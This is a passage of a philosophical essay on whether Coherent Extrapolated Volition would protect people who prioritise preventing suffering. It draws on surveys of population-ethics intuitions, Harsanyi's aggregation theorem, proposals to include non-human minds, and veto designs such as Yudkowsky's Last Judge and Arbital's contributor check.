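William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise a more general doubt about convergence in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think most people with power would be unlikely to come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it, even in good conditions where everybody has superintelligent advisers.

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that nearly everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose. As technology gets better at supplying exactly what each person ultimately wants, a life designed for maximum bliss will look less and less like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference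 in direction will leave them very far apart.

This suggests that agreement will last longest on the worst suffering. Almost every view treats relieving agony as one of the most important improvements, so people can reflect for a long time before they disagree about it. They are likely to disagree much sooner about whether a galaxy of happy people justifies a few miserable ones. Reflection would then bring the suffering-focused minority many allies for its narrow objections but few for its broad ones.

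The history of moral progress doesn't help much in predicting the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and building movements. Farmed animals can't do that, and factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Yudkowsky could reply that buying chicken is a decision and not a volition, and that nobody knows what the buyers would want after extrapolation. But if so, past progress against slavery isn't evidence of what people would want after extrapolation either.

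The argument centres on a dilemma about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If realism is correct, people who reason well may discover the same truths. But those truths would probably strike most people as strange, and they might not want to act on them. Some realists hold that believing an act is wrong always gives you some motive to avoid it. In that case, people who suspect the truth is unwelcome may prefer not to find out. Other realists think you can sincerely believe an act is wrong and not care.

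If the threshold view is the moral truth, CEV makes it harder to avoid finding out, because the AI extrapolates people who know more, whether or not they would have sought that knowledge. Yudkowsky wants people extrapolated as they wish to be, though, so somebody might ask the AI to leave out any knowledge that would turn them against having descendants. And if people can believe a moral truth without being moved by it, CEV offers little protection against their ignoring it. Humanity's extrapolated selves could all agree that no number of happy lives makes up for one life of torture, and still want to fill the galaxy with people. The AI acts on what they want, so it would help them do it. A moral truth might do little to move Tomasik, for example, who doesn't believe that there are any and asks why we would care about them if there were.

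If moral realism is true, reflection could also eliminate the suffering-focused minority. If the correct view is classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally, better reasoning would tend to convert suffering-focused people to it. Realism therefore makes it more likely that the minority becomes nearly everybody or nearly nobody, depending on which moral view is true.

If there are no such truths, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason why people would reach the same views. Each person would idealise their own views by a procedure they chose, and ethics has many "free parameters", settings that consistency and factual knowledge leave open. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. The rate at which happiness makes up for suffering looks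 like a clear example of a free parameter, since someone could know everything about brains and still set it at one to one, a thousand to one or infinity.

On this account, there would probably always be some people who put suffering first and many who did not. Those who put suffering first would also come to differ in their priorities. One might worry mainly about insects, another about digital minds, and a third about the single worst-off being in the universe. Their numbers could hold steady while they shared fewer demands, which would reduce their influence under a rule that rewards clear agreement.

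This justifies only limited pessimism. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to reach something near the best possible future, which they believe is a very small target, and they place more hope in trade between people who continue to disagree. Forbidding the creation of minds for torture is a far easier target, because people who set the exchange rate at one to one and people who set it at a thousand to one can both support the ban.

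### What people say today

Psychologists have asked living people to weigh suffering against happiness, though nobody can survey extrapolated humanity. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants recruited in the United States. In the first, some participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said that 76% of the people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. Other participants imagined that everyone had a mixture of both feelings during their life, and said on average that 75% of the time would have to be happy.

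The next two experiments varied how intense the feelings were. In the last of the three, the researchers stipulated that the happiness and unhappiness were equally strong, so that anyone who had an hour of each would call the whole experience neutral.

| Participants | Happy people feel | Unhappy people feel | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
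| 474 (both versions) | As if falling in love | As if under torture | 76% | 3.1 |
| 356 (four groups) | Extreme happiness | Extreme unhappiness | 72% | 2.6 |
| | Mild happiness | Extreme unhappiness | 82% | 4.5 |
| | Extreme happiness | Mild unhappiness | 62% | 1.6 |
| | Mild happiness | Mild unhappiness | 65% | 1.8 |
| 278 (both versions) | Mild happiness | Equally intense unhappiness | 62% | 1.6 |

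The result for equal intensities is the most useful because it suggests that people give suffering extra moral weight and don't just imagine it as more intense. But the most common answer in that experiment was 51%, and the 37% of participants who answered 50% or 51% treated happiness and suffering as equal or nearly equal.

The averages fit a mild version of the weighted view and are far from the threshold view. In the first experiment, the average participant would have accepted a world where 240 people lived in something like constant torture if the other 760 were in love. Someone with this view might well support a ban on creating minds for torture, since the ban would sacrifice so little. They would have no reason to stop life from spreading through space unless they expected about a quarter of it to be in agony.

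People have expressed stronger views in response to other questions. In a pilot for the same research, 172 people considered pressing a button to create a world with 10 people who generally suffer. The median participant wanted 1,000 happy people in it, a hundred for each person who suffers. In their preliminary work, Caviola and colleagues found that people generally asked for more happiness when creating a population than when judging one. They also describe an earlier pilot by other researchers, in which participants could give one person a minute of intense pain so that ten others would each have a minute of equally intense pleasure. Only 14 people took part. All of them refused, and 13 said that no number of people would be enough.

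The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites two more surveys. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute asked 14,866 people what a future civilisation should strive for, and minimising suffering was the most popular aim. In a poll of 99 people that Tomasik ran in 2015, about 45% would not accept one minute of extreme suffering for any number of additional happy years. This result is the closest of these to a threshold view, but the poll was small and was about what people would choose for themselves. The larger survey is harder to interpret, because people can rank an aim first and still be willing to give up a little of it for a lot of something else.

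Some of the evidence, however, suggests that people give happiness and suffering equal weight. When Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives, they judged adding an extremely happy person to be about as good as adding an extremely unhappy person was bad. A repeat with 369 people gave the same result, whether the world was empty or already held 10 billion. MacAskill has emphasised this symmetry. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is it good to make happy people?"* objects that he reports answers to one specific question and leaves out the other findings, in which suffering counts for more. The objection is fair, but the symmetrical answers still make it hard to say that ordinary people already lean towards preventing suffering, since whether they do depends on the question.

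More recently, Oparina (2026) asked a representative sample of 2,068 people in the United Kingdom how they would distribute satisfaction with life. The median answers fit a formula that adds up roughly the square root of each person's satisfaction. Under that formula, a small rise for someone at 2 is worth about twice as much as an equal rise for someone at 8. People evidently care more about those who are doing badly. But the formula has no threshold, so a large enough gain for the satisfied always makes up for a loss to the miserable. The survey also asked about satisfaction, which is not the same as happiness or the absence of agony.

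### From present answers to extrapolated ones

Two of the experiments by Caviola and colleagues give limited evidence about the effect of reflection. Some participants were told to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. One choice was between 1,000 people at the top of a happiness scale and a million people halfway up it. On a seven-point scale, where higher numbers favour the million, the average was 2.9 for the gut reactions and 3.5 for the considered ones. Reflection made people care more about total happiness, which counts against the hope that it would make them lose interest in filling the universe.

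But it also made them care more about the total amount of suffering. When participants had to choose between sparing 1,000 people the worst misery and sparing a billion people misery half as bad, those who reflected were somewhat more inclined to spare the billion. If longer reflection had the same effect, people would take both vast happiness and vast suffering more seriously, but the experiments do not show which concern would grow faster. They also did not test whether reflection changes how much happiness people think it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering.

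Another result suggests that many present opinions would not survive any form of reflection. In an experiment with 482 people, participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100 and 1,000 more at −90 to a world with only the first 1,000. The extra people live in nearly the worst misery imaginable, but they raise the average. Yet when asked in general terms, participants said it was bad to create unhappy people even if this raised the average. Of those who considered unhappy populations, 35% contradicted themselves in this way. An AI would have to work out which of the two opinions each person would give up. Those who gave up the preference for a higher average would move towards the suffering-focused, who all regard adding the extra 1,000 people as a disaster.

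Learning where their intuitions come from could move people in the opposite direction. Caviola and colleagues suggest that evolution may have made us more sensitive to bad events than to good ones, because failing to avoid a danger can kill you and missing an opportunity usually doesn't. Someone who learned this might decide that their horror of suffering was a bias and correct for it. They might equally decide that the origin of a feeling has no bearing on whether it is right, since our fondness for happiness evolved too.

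Similarly, participants in another experiment mildly preferred a happy civilisation of one billion people to one of ten billion, even though the researchers had assured them that there would be several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. This preference may come partly from a fear of overcrowding, which several participants mentioned in their comments, rather than from a wish to keep humanity small. A person who knew more would presumably stop worrying about crowds that could not occur.

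For these reasons, the surveys are weak evidence about extrapolated volitions. Participants who were asked to think hard did so for a few minutes, while CEV concerns what people would want after thinking for years and arguing with the rest of humanity. Nearly all the participants were also American or British, whereas CEV would include everyone.

The averages are also a problem, because coherence depends on how many people hold a view and how strongly. An average of 62% could come from a population in which everybody gives suffering slightly more weight, or from one in which most people weigh suffering and happiness equally and a few would accept no trade at all. Under CEV, those few might be able to block something that nobody in the first population would want to block. *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, an outside review, proposes a survey that would come a little closer to what CEV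 requires. It would give people more time, add further options to each choice, and show them the unpleasant conclusions their answers lead to before asking whether they wanted to change their answers.

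## Whether adding up wishes favours indifference

If the people who put suffering first are a minority after reflection, an AI still has to combine their wishes with everyone else's, and Yudkowsky's rules about coherence don't include a formula for this. The usual proposal is a weighted sum. The AI assigns a number to how much each person wants each possible future, multiplies it by that person's weight, adds up the results and picks the future with the highest total. People who are truly indifferent don't affect which future the AI picks, however many there are. The greater risk to the minority is that a very large number of people who care a little will outweigh a few strong objections.

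### Why the wishes end up in a sum

The numbers are utilities in a technical sense that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who measured preferences by the gambles people would accept. We give a person's worst future the number 0 and their best future 1. To place another future on the scale, we ask whether they would rather have it for certain or gamble between the best and the worst. If they would gamble only when the best future had at least a 70% chance, that other future has a utility of 0.7.

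In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under conditions most people find modest, a decision-maker acting for a group has to add such numbers up. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* adapts the conditions to an AI:

1. Every person, and the AI, has preferences that obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. If everybody prefers A to B, the AI prefers A to B.
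3. There is at least one pair of options on which everybody has the same preference.

It follows that the AI must act as if it were maximising

c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first person's utility, c₁ is a fixed weight for that person, and so on for all n people.

If the weights are not fixed, the AI can choose an option that nobody prefers, as an example from the discussion of the theorem shows. Alice puts a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob puts them at 100 and 150, so both would rather cure breast cancer. Suppose the AI doubles Alice's figure for breast cancer, because the disease mostly affects women, and doubles Bob's figure for prostate cancer. Prostate cancer then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and breast cancer 30 + 150 = 180, so the AI picks the cure that neither of them prefers. The same flaw affects an arrangement the suffering-focused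 might like, in which they get extra weight on questions about suffering and ordinary weight on everything else.

The theorem also largely rules out an AI with compassion of its own. An AI with a strong preference that no person shared would sometimes overrule a unanimous choice, violating condition 2. In a sum over human beings, a starving fawn therefore counts only to the extent that someone minds that it is starving.

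Some suffering-focused people don't satisfy condition 1 because their preferences violate continuity, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* lists among the usual axioms. Continuity requires that if one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is better than the second. If the three prospects are a happy world, an empty world and a world of torture, someone with a lexical view thinks that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture makes the gamble worse than the empty world, so no ordinary number can represent how bad they think torture is. The same is true of the threshold view when suffering is severe enough to cross its threshold. An AI that insisted on adding would have to treat these people as caring about torture a great deal, which understates what they believe.

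The economist Amartya Sen raised a more famous objection. As a commenter on *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* summarises it, Harsanyi showed that we should add up von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers but did not connect them with how well people's lives go. This is damaging to attempts to derive utilitarianism from the theorem, but less so to CEV, which is about what people want. Still, a sum of wishes may not track the amount of suffering in the world, because the two totals can move in opposite directions.

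### One question at a time, or everything at once

Harsanyi's conditions determine the form of the sum but not the weights. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by a thousand leaves her preferences unchanged but gives them a thousand times the weight in the sum. The AI therefore needs a normalisation, a rule for putting different people's preferences on one scale. In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), Yudkowsky called the choice of scale the big issue. Another commenter, gwern, pointed out that an AI that ignored scaling would give people an incentive to become "utility monsters", beings who gain so much more utility from everything than others do that maximising the sum would mean giving them everything.

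No neutral fact determines the right scale. According to Nebel, the philosopher John Broome holds that judging one person's benefit to count for more than another's is already an ethical judgement. The simplest normalisation, which sounds fair, gives everybody the same range, with 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. The result depends heavily on which outcomes are included.

Suppose the AI considers a single question, such as whether to plant forests on other planets, and scales each person's preferences so that the answer they prefer gets 1 and the other gets 0. Someone who would slightly enjoy the forests then counts as much as someone who would be horrified by them. This amounts to a vote in which indifferent people abstain, so if 60% of people mildly favour planting, 30% don't care and 10% are horrified, planting wins by 0.6 to 0.1.

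The result changes if the AI scales people over everything they care about. A person's stake in a question is then the fraction of everything they care about that depends on it. If the forests account for a hundredth of what each mild supporter cares about and three tenths of what each opponent does, planting gets 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and the opposition gets 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the AI leaves the planets alone.

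The economists Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved in 1977 that this sort of problem is hard to avoid. As a commenter called Nisan explains in the discussion of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, a method that uses people's utilities only up to scale must either change its answer when some outcomes are removed or make sudden jumps. When utilities are scaled on one question, a person who doesn't care about the forests counts for 0, but jumps to 1 if they come to like the idea even slightly.

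Developers who train chatbots already pool people's preferences, and they lose much of the information about how strong those preferences are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers, developers train a model to predict those choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the model rates highly. Each choice records which answer someone preferred but not how strongly. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that standard pooled training matched the majority group's judgements 56.2% of the time and the worst-served group's 40.3% of the time. Training separately on each group's preferences narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6. The two minority groups gained 27.6 and 32.8 points, and the majority gained 7.3.

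The analogy is limited because the study covers judgements that people actually made, in "noise-free" settings, and measures how often the system agreed with each group rather than how much each group had at stake. But it suggests that pooling can disadvantage minorities without anyone intending it.

### When a minority can block

With everybody on the same range, it is easy to work out when an objection succeeds. Let the objectors be a share m of humanity, each with a stake of t. The remaining share, 1 − m, want the disputed thing with an average stake of s. Allowing it adds (1 − m) × s to the total and takes away m × t, so the AI refrains when

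m × t > (1 − m) × s.

Dividing both sides by 1 − m shows that the objectors lose if the average stake of the rest of humanity exceeds t × m/(1 − m).

| Objectors' share of humanity | Limit if they care about nothing else (t = 1) | Limit if t = 0.5 | Limit if t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.022 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.050 |

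If everybody else is indifferent, s is 0 and even one objector in a million gets their way. But a tenth of humanity who care about nothing except stopping the forests still lose if the other nine tenths have an average stake of 0.12. A twentieth of humanity lose if the rest have an average stake of 0.06. Since s is an average, it makes no difference whether everybody else has a stake of 0.06 or a tenth of them have a stake of 0.6 and the others have none.

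Almost nobody has a stake of 1 in a single question, and someone who worries about many kinds of suffering must divide their stake among them. Suppose the tenth who object care equally about farmed animals, wild animals, digital minds and laboratory universes, and about nothing else, so their stake in each is 0.25. If everyone else has a stake of 0.03 in each practice, the objectors lose all four disputes by 0.027 to 0.025. If they cared only about farmed animals, they would win that dispute by 0.1 to 0.027.

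Adding up wishes therefore gives single-minded people an advantage on the question they care about. Pluralists, who also value friendship, honesty and freedom, have less of their range left for suffering, even when nobody disputes those other values. The common range also limits how much any conviction can count, which will frustrate people with lexical views. They may believe that one life of torture is worse than the loss of any amount of happiness, but their stake can't exceed 1.

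Adding up wishes also gives "no" the same weight as "yes", whereas Yudkowsky's original rules favour "no". Counting opposition double would double every limit in the table, so the determined tenth would lose only once the others' average stake exceeded 0.22. But it would also bring back the kind of mistake the AI made with Alice and Bob. Suppose one project benefits the first of two neighbours by 3 and harms the second by 2, and another project does the reverse. Together the projects leave each neighbour better off by 1, but an AI that counts opposition double scores each project at 3 − 4 = −1 and refuses both.

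### What belongs in "everything"

The minority's chances also depend on what the AI includes in "everything people care about". In the invented figures below, a tenth of humanity opposes the forests and nine tenths would like them.

| Futures on the list | Objectors' stake | Others' stake | Objectors' total | Others' total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All likely futures, including famine and extinction | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.0009 | No forests |
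| Only futures in which everybody is safe and fed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Forests |
| All likely futures, plus a galaxy full of torture | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0009 | Forests |

When famine is among the options, food and survival take up most of the range between most people's best and worst outcomes, and forests on distant planets hardly count. Once the AI has guaranteed food and survival and removed the options without them, the same mild liking for forests takes up a tenth of the range. This gives more added weight to the majority's mild preference than to the view of the objectors, who already cared a lot about the forests.

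A galaxy full of torture affects the objectors differently. Someone who thinks a million times as much suffering is a million times as bad will find the forests trivial next to the galaxy, so their stake in the forests almost disappears. Most other people would be appalled by the galaxy too, but their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the numbers, so the galaxy stretches their range much less. The people who take the scale of suffering most seriously therefore lose most of their influence over ordinary amounts of it, merely because something much worse is conceivable.

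Yudkowsky's comments on the problem suggest a remedy. He imagined an auction in which all participants have the same amount of money. He thought that people should perhaps be able to pay to prevent an outcome as well as to bring one about, and that removing an outcome from the list should sometimes change what they have to pay. In such an auction, preventing the galaxy of torture would cost almost nothing, because nobody else wants it, so the objectors could spend their money on stopping the forests. But people who were already safe and fed would also have money to spare, and some would spend it on forests.

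### Hamburgers, wilderness and simulated insects

Arbital's forecast that a small group of animal advocates should be decisive rests on the claim that most people wouldn't get "huge amounts of utility" from hurting animals. The forecast may be right, but the majority could outweigh the advocates with much less than huge utility. If animal advocates are 5% of humanity and animals make up 30% of what they care about, they contribute 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. The other 95% outweigh them if their opposing stake averages 1.6% of what they care about, since 0.95 × 0.016 = 0.0152.

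JGWeissman made a better argument in the discussion of Tomasik's essay. Most people value eating hamburgers, not animal suffering, JGWeissman wrote, and an AI could give them hamburgers without making any animal suffer. So s should measure how much more people value a hamburger from a cow than the best alternative the AI can provide, not the whole pleasure of eating hamburgers. Suppose hamburgers make up 2% of what the average person cares about, and the alternative is 95% as good. The stake in keeping the cows is then only 0.001. A group of 5% with a stake of 0.1 outweighs the other 95% of people by 0.005 to 0.00095. If the alternative is perfect, the majority has no stake in keeping the cows, and a single vegan is enough to outweigh them.

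This seems to me the strongest reason for a suffering-focused person to be hopeful about a sum, and it extends well beyond food.

 Wherever suffering is a by-product of something people want, an AI that can supply the thing without the suffering reduces s almost to nothing.

The argument fails when the suffering is part of what people want, or when avoiding it takes a lot of resources. For example, somebody who wants real predators to hunt real deer won't accept robots, so without the hunt they would lose everything they value in wilderness. Tomasik gives an example of the second case, in which people simulate the history of their ancestors and include astronomical numbers of sentient insects, most of which die shortly after birth. Nobody wants the insects to suffer, but sparing them may take a lot of resources.

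JGWeissman replied that a few such simulations were no reason to give up a wonderful future, since they would take only a tiny fraction of its computing power and the future would contain far more of other things worth having. That small fraction may help the objectors. If sparing the insects takes 1% of everybody's resources, and people value resources in proportion, s is 0.01. The 5% with a stake of 0.3 then outweigh the other 95% by 0.015 to 0.0095. If it takes 2%, they lose by 0.019 to 0.015. People with ordinary wants would hardly notice either loss, because someone with a thousand palaces doesn't much miss ten. The most stubborn opponents would be those who want as many happy minds as possible and count every lost computer as lost lives.

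Such people are an even greater obstacle to broad objections. If 9% of humanity want to fill the universe with happy people, and this is nine tenths of what they care about, they contribute 0.081 even without the mildly interested. A suffering-focused tenth who want life to stay in the solar system would need a stake above 0.81 to outweigh them. No substitute would satisfy both sides, because each wants what the other wants to prevent.

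### Two stories about a callous majority

In Yudkowsky's 2004 story, 80% of humanity outvote the "nice" 20% and pass a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create minds and torture them. The majority might win a vote just because the rule does them no harm, but if we add up how much everyone cares, they must also gain something from it. If preventing such torture is half of what the nice people care about, their opposition counts for 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of the total. The rule then passes only if it accounts for more than an eighth of what the majority care about on average, since 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1.

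People may care a great deal about being free to use their own computers. If that freedom has a stake of 0.2, the rule passes by 0.16 to 0.1. But the freedom to torture minds is probably a very small part of it, worth perhaps 0.001. An AI that maximises a sum compares all the possible rules, including one that allows everything except torture. The majority loses 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 from that exception and the minority gains 0.1, so the AI adopts it. Even if enforcing the exception meant inspecting everybody's computers, and each of the 80% lost another 0.1 from the loss of privacy, the majority's total loss would be about 0.081, which is still less than 0.1, so the AI would keep the exception. A minority is therefore much safer when the AI can search for amendments than when it must accept or reject a proposal whole.

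Arbital's later version, the "selfish bastards" problem, removes this way out, because its 90% majority want to rule over artificial people. If the objectors' stake is 0.5, the majority need an average stake of 0.056 to outweigh them, which isn't much for people who already have everything else they want.

Substitutes might help again. An AI could provide courtiers who bow convincingly and feel nothing, and anyone who wanted only the experience of ruling would have no reason to refuse them. Others might insist on real subjects who can be humiliated. If a fifth of the 90% insisted, with a stake of 0.3 each, the average stake across the 90% would be 0.06, and slavery would win by 0.054 to 0.05. About 18% of humanity would have imposed it, even though the rest of the 90% were content with substitutes. Arbital's answer is to have the people who contributed to building the AI check the result,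 rather than to change how wishes are added up.

### Whose wishes go into the sum

The artificial slaves have no weight in any of these calculations because CEV's extrapolation base, the set of beings whose volitions it extrapolates and counts, contains only living humans. Tomasik calls that choice arbitrary and asks why it leaves out animals, dead humans and humans who might have been born. A commenter on Arbital's page lists several rival schemes, including equal weight for everyone who has ever lived and weight in proportion to people's present influence. Each would change m. If the rich counted for more, for instance, the suffering-focused minority's share would depend on how many rich people it could persuade.

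Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, makes the most developed case for a wider base. Moret's alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would have the AI do what all present and future sentient beings would agree they wanted if they thought for much longer and in better conditions. Moret begins with two deliberately bad proposals, which extrapolate only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, or only men. If we could include everyone, we would reject both because the people left out would run too great a risk, even though enough reflection might lead the executive to care about everybody and men to care equally about women. Moret thinks that animals and digital minds run the same kind of risk under CEV.

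Moret expects non-human minds to face a greater risk than humans. People usually care more about those who resemble them, and we already inflict enormous suffering on farmed animals for taste. Non-human minds are also easier to harm on a vast scale. Digital minds can be copied easily, and wild animals go on reproducing and suffering without anyone's help, whereas human victims would try to escape or seize control. It is often hard to tell whether an insect or a program is suffering, so people may hurt it without knowing.

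The proposal needs a rule for beings who don't exist yet. An AI that tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it had acted could cheat by creating huge numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes. Moret therefore has the AI consult only beings who exist when it makes each decision, and include new ones once they exist. If people spread wild animals to another planet, each animal's extrapolated volition would count from birth and would be extremely opposed to that animal's suffering. Moret concludes that it would become almost impossible for the AI to cause or allow astronomical suffering.

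This protection begins only after the victims exist. The rule might rescue a tortured mind quickly, but it gives the mind no say in whether anyone creates it, and for somebody with a lexical view, even a second of torture is too much. Moret replies in part that those already in the base will foresee how newcomers will change the AI's behaviour. But that foresight protects the newcomers only if existing members care about them or want to avoid being outvoted by them.

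There is a serious chance that insects would outvote humans. Tomasik's figures are 10^18 insects and 10^10 humans, so if every creature's wishes were scaled to the same range, humanity would have one hundred-millionth of the total weight. Even if humans cared about nothing else, they would lose any dispute in which the average insect's opposing stake was more than one hundred-millionth of its range. Moret would include every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, so the outcome would depend heavily on how much weight each one received.

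One of Yudkowsky's replies on Arbital to proposals of this kind is that you could be wrong about animals. If we should care about mammals, and would realise it after thinking for long enough, our extrapolated volitions will protect them anyway. If we shouldn't, putting mammals in the base makes a mistake permanent. Moret answers that uncertainty about whether a being can be harmed is a reason for care and not for exclusion. Yudkowsky's reply also assumes that what nearly everyone would decide after reflection is right, which suffering-focused people who expect to remain a minority will dispute.

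Another reply is that extrapolated animals might have preferences we would bitterly regret including. In Arbital's example, animals outvote humans and choose a world in which they become God-Emperors over other suffering animals. Moret thinks this is much less likely than the disasters CEV might allow, because the victims would also be in the extrapolation base, and hardly any wish is as strong as the wish to escape unbearable pain. Under the blocking condition, that is a good answer if there are many victims with a lot at stake. But it depends on extrapolation making a deer wise enough to judge the future of the galaxy while leaving its wish to avoid pain intact.

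Yudkowsky raised a similar difficulty about human infants in 2004. He argued that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult human, so extrapolating the infant on its own terms might produce a strange "super-infant" instead. Moret admits that we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want. That uncertainty is a reason not to rely on the squirrel's judgement about politics or art, but it hardly weakens the guess that the squirrel would rather not be eaten alive.

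Arbital concedes that its arguments from error and alien preferences, taken alone, would equally justify extrapolating only the people who contributed to the project. It therefore also appeals to fairness, including whether people who care about animals should have to spend their own influence on them, and to the simplicity of "everyone now alive" as a line that rival groups could agree on. Animals can't withdraw their support if the project leaves them out, but neither can young children or uncontacted tribes, whom Arbital includes on the grounds that ignoring powerless people would be the act of a jerk. Moret says the same of ignoring powerless animals. Arbital can still reply that children have relatives who might take offence, but this better explains why excluding children would be imprudent than why it would be wrong.

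Yudkowsky's 2004 paper allows the majority to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in a later round. If wishes are added up, that might be one of the hardest proposals to pass. A ban on cruelty deprives people only of whatever they wanted from the cruelty, while counting the wishes of more beings reduces people's influence over everything. People who would happily stop hurting chimpanzees might refuse to share power with them, and would refuse far more firmly to share it with ants.

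Moret doesn't conclude that anyone should try to implement the wider proposal. An AI built to value digital minds might create many of them and then, through some error, fail to recognise their suffering. If the sign of its goal were reversed, the result would be worse still, because the AI would pursue the opposite of what every sentient being wanted. And if some of the people in charge strongly preferred ordinary CEV, pressing for the alternative could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off than if nobody had tried.

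## Giving the minority a veto

Adding up everyone's wishes protects the suffering-focused minority only when other people have little at stake. A veto could protect the minority even when others want something badly. It lets its holders block an outcome but not choose what happens instead, which suits people whose main aim is to prevent something. Three proposed designs differ in who can block, what they can block and what happens after a block.

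| Design | Who can block | What they can block | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Judge | One person | The whole plan | The programmers give up or try another method, with at most three tries in all |
| Contributor check | The people who helped to build the AI, after extrapolation | The whole plan | The AI makes a second plan without the most callous wishes, and shuts down if the contributors refuse that too |
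| Proportional veto | Any group whose members agree | A share of futures that matches the group's size | The AI chooses among the remaining futures |

### One person with an off switch

The programmers would pick Yudkowsky's Last Judge for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge could answer only 1, to let the AI's plan proceed, or 0, to stop it, and could not ask for changes. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky writes. A judge who could change the plan would be ruling the world, while a veto leaves humanity no worse off than before. Arbital suggests that the volunteer judge could sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only that the plan failed.

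A person with unlimited vetoes could steer the outcome by refusing every plan until one suited them. Yudkowsky therefore allows about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). After a refusal, the programmers might extrapolate an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. The push might help animals, but one generic human contains no minorities, so the tenth of humanity who put suffering first could lose whatever weight they had in the original plan.

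The judge's veto helps the minority only if the judge shares their concern. A judge drawn by lot from humanity would have a one in ten chance of being suffering-focused, and even a suffering-focused judge would have to accept or refuse the whole plan. If the plan ended disease and factory farming on Earth and also planted forests on a thousand planets, pressing 0 would prevent the forests but keep the disease and the factory farms.

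Yudkowsky also doubts that people in the past should have a veto over the future. He suggests that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He thinks something about any good future is bound to horrify us, because people's values will improve. A veto should therefore worry suffering-focused people too. If extrapolated humanity came to care about wild animals and decided to redesign every predator on Earth, a present-day judge who loved lions might see a catastrophe and press 0.

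### Why the starting procedure has no bill of rights

The programmers could write a few prohibitions into the AI from the start instead of relying on a judge's conscience. Yudkowsky rejects this, partly because he expects to get three rights in ten wrong. He also argues that an AI can find inalienable rights only in people's minds, so a right that a programmer writes in is only that programmer's opinion.

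He tests this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build such an AI and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. The rest of us would want them to extrapolate the volition of all humanity instead of writing in their own principles, and it is hard to exempt ourselves from the same advice.

Someone who questioned Yudkowsky wanted only for people to have power over themselves and nobody else. Yudkowsky replied that this also decides for everyone how people may affect one another. He prefers to start with a collective procedure because a collective can later vote to leave individuals alone. If the AI began by giving each person control of a separate sphere, nobody would have the authority to change those spheres.

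These reasons are convincing against a long list of rights but less so against a single narrow one. If three rights in ten are mistakes, any given right has a 30% chance of being one, and the important question is how much harm the mistake would do. A mistaken right to private property could spoil a whole civilisation, while a mistaken ban on creating minds for torture would do humanity very little harm. Reversibility also doesn't help the victims, because if humanity adopted the ban a century late, the minds tortured during that century would already have suffered.

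Yudkowsky could answer that everyone thinks the prohibition they favour is the harmless exception. The al-Qaeda programmers might say the same about a ban on blasphemy.

### A check by the people who built the AI

Arbital's later design, its answer to the "selfish bastards" who want artificial slaves, works as follows:

1. The AI extrapolates everybody and works out a plan.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and finds out whether they would accept the plan. They can vote yes or no but can't amend it.
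3. If they refuse, the AI extrapolates everybody again. This time it leaves out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote on the new plan. If they refuse again, the AI shuts down safely and its makers think again.

Two further rules prevent bargaining. The AI extrapolates everybody as though they weren't worried about the check, so that nobody adjusts their wishes to pass it. It also ignores any hope the contributors have that the second plan might suit them better, so they can refuse the first plan only if they find it too horrible to allow.

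Arbital defends the third step as poetic justice. People who think it acceptable to act without regard for others can hardly complain when the contributors disregard them in turn and leave out that part of them.

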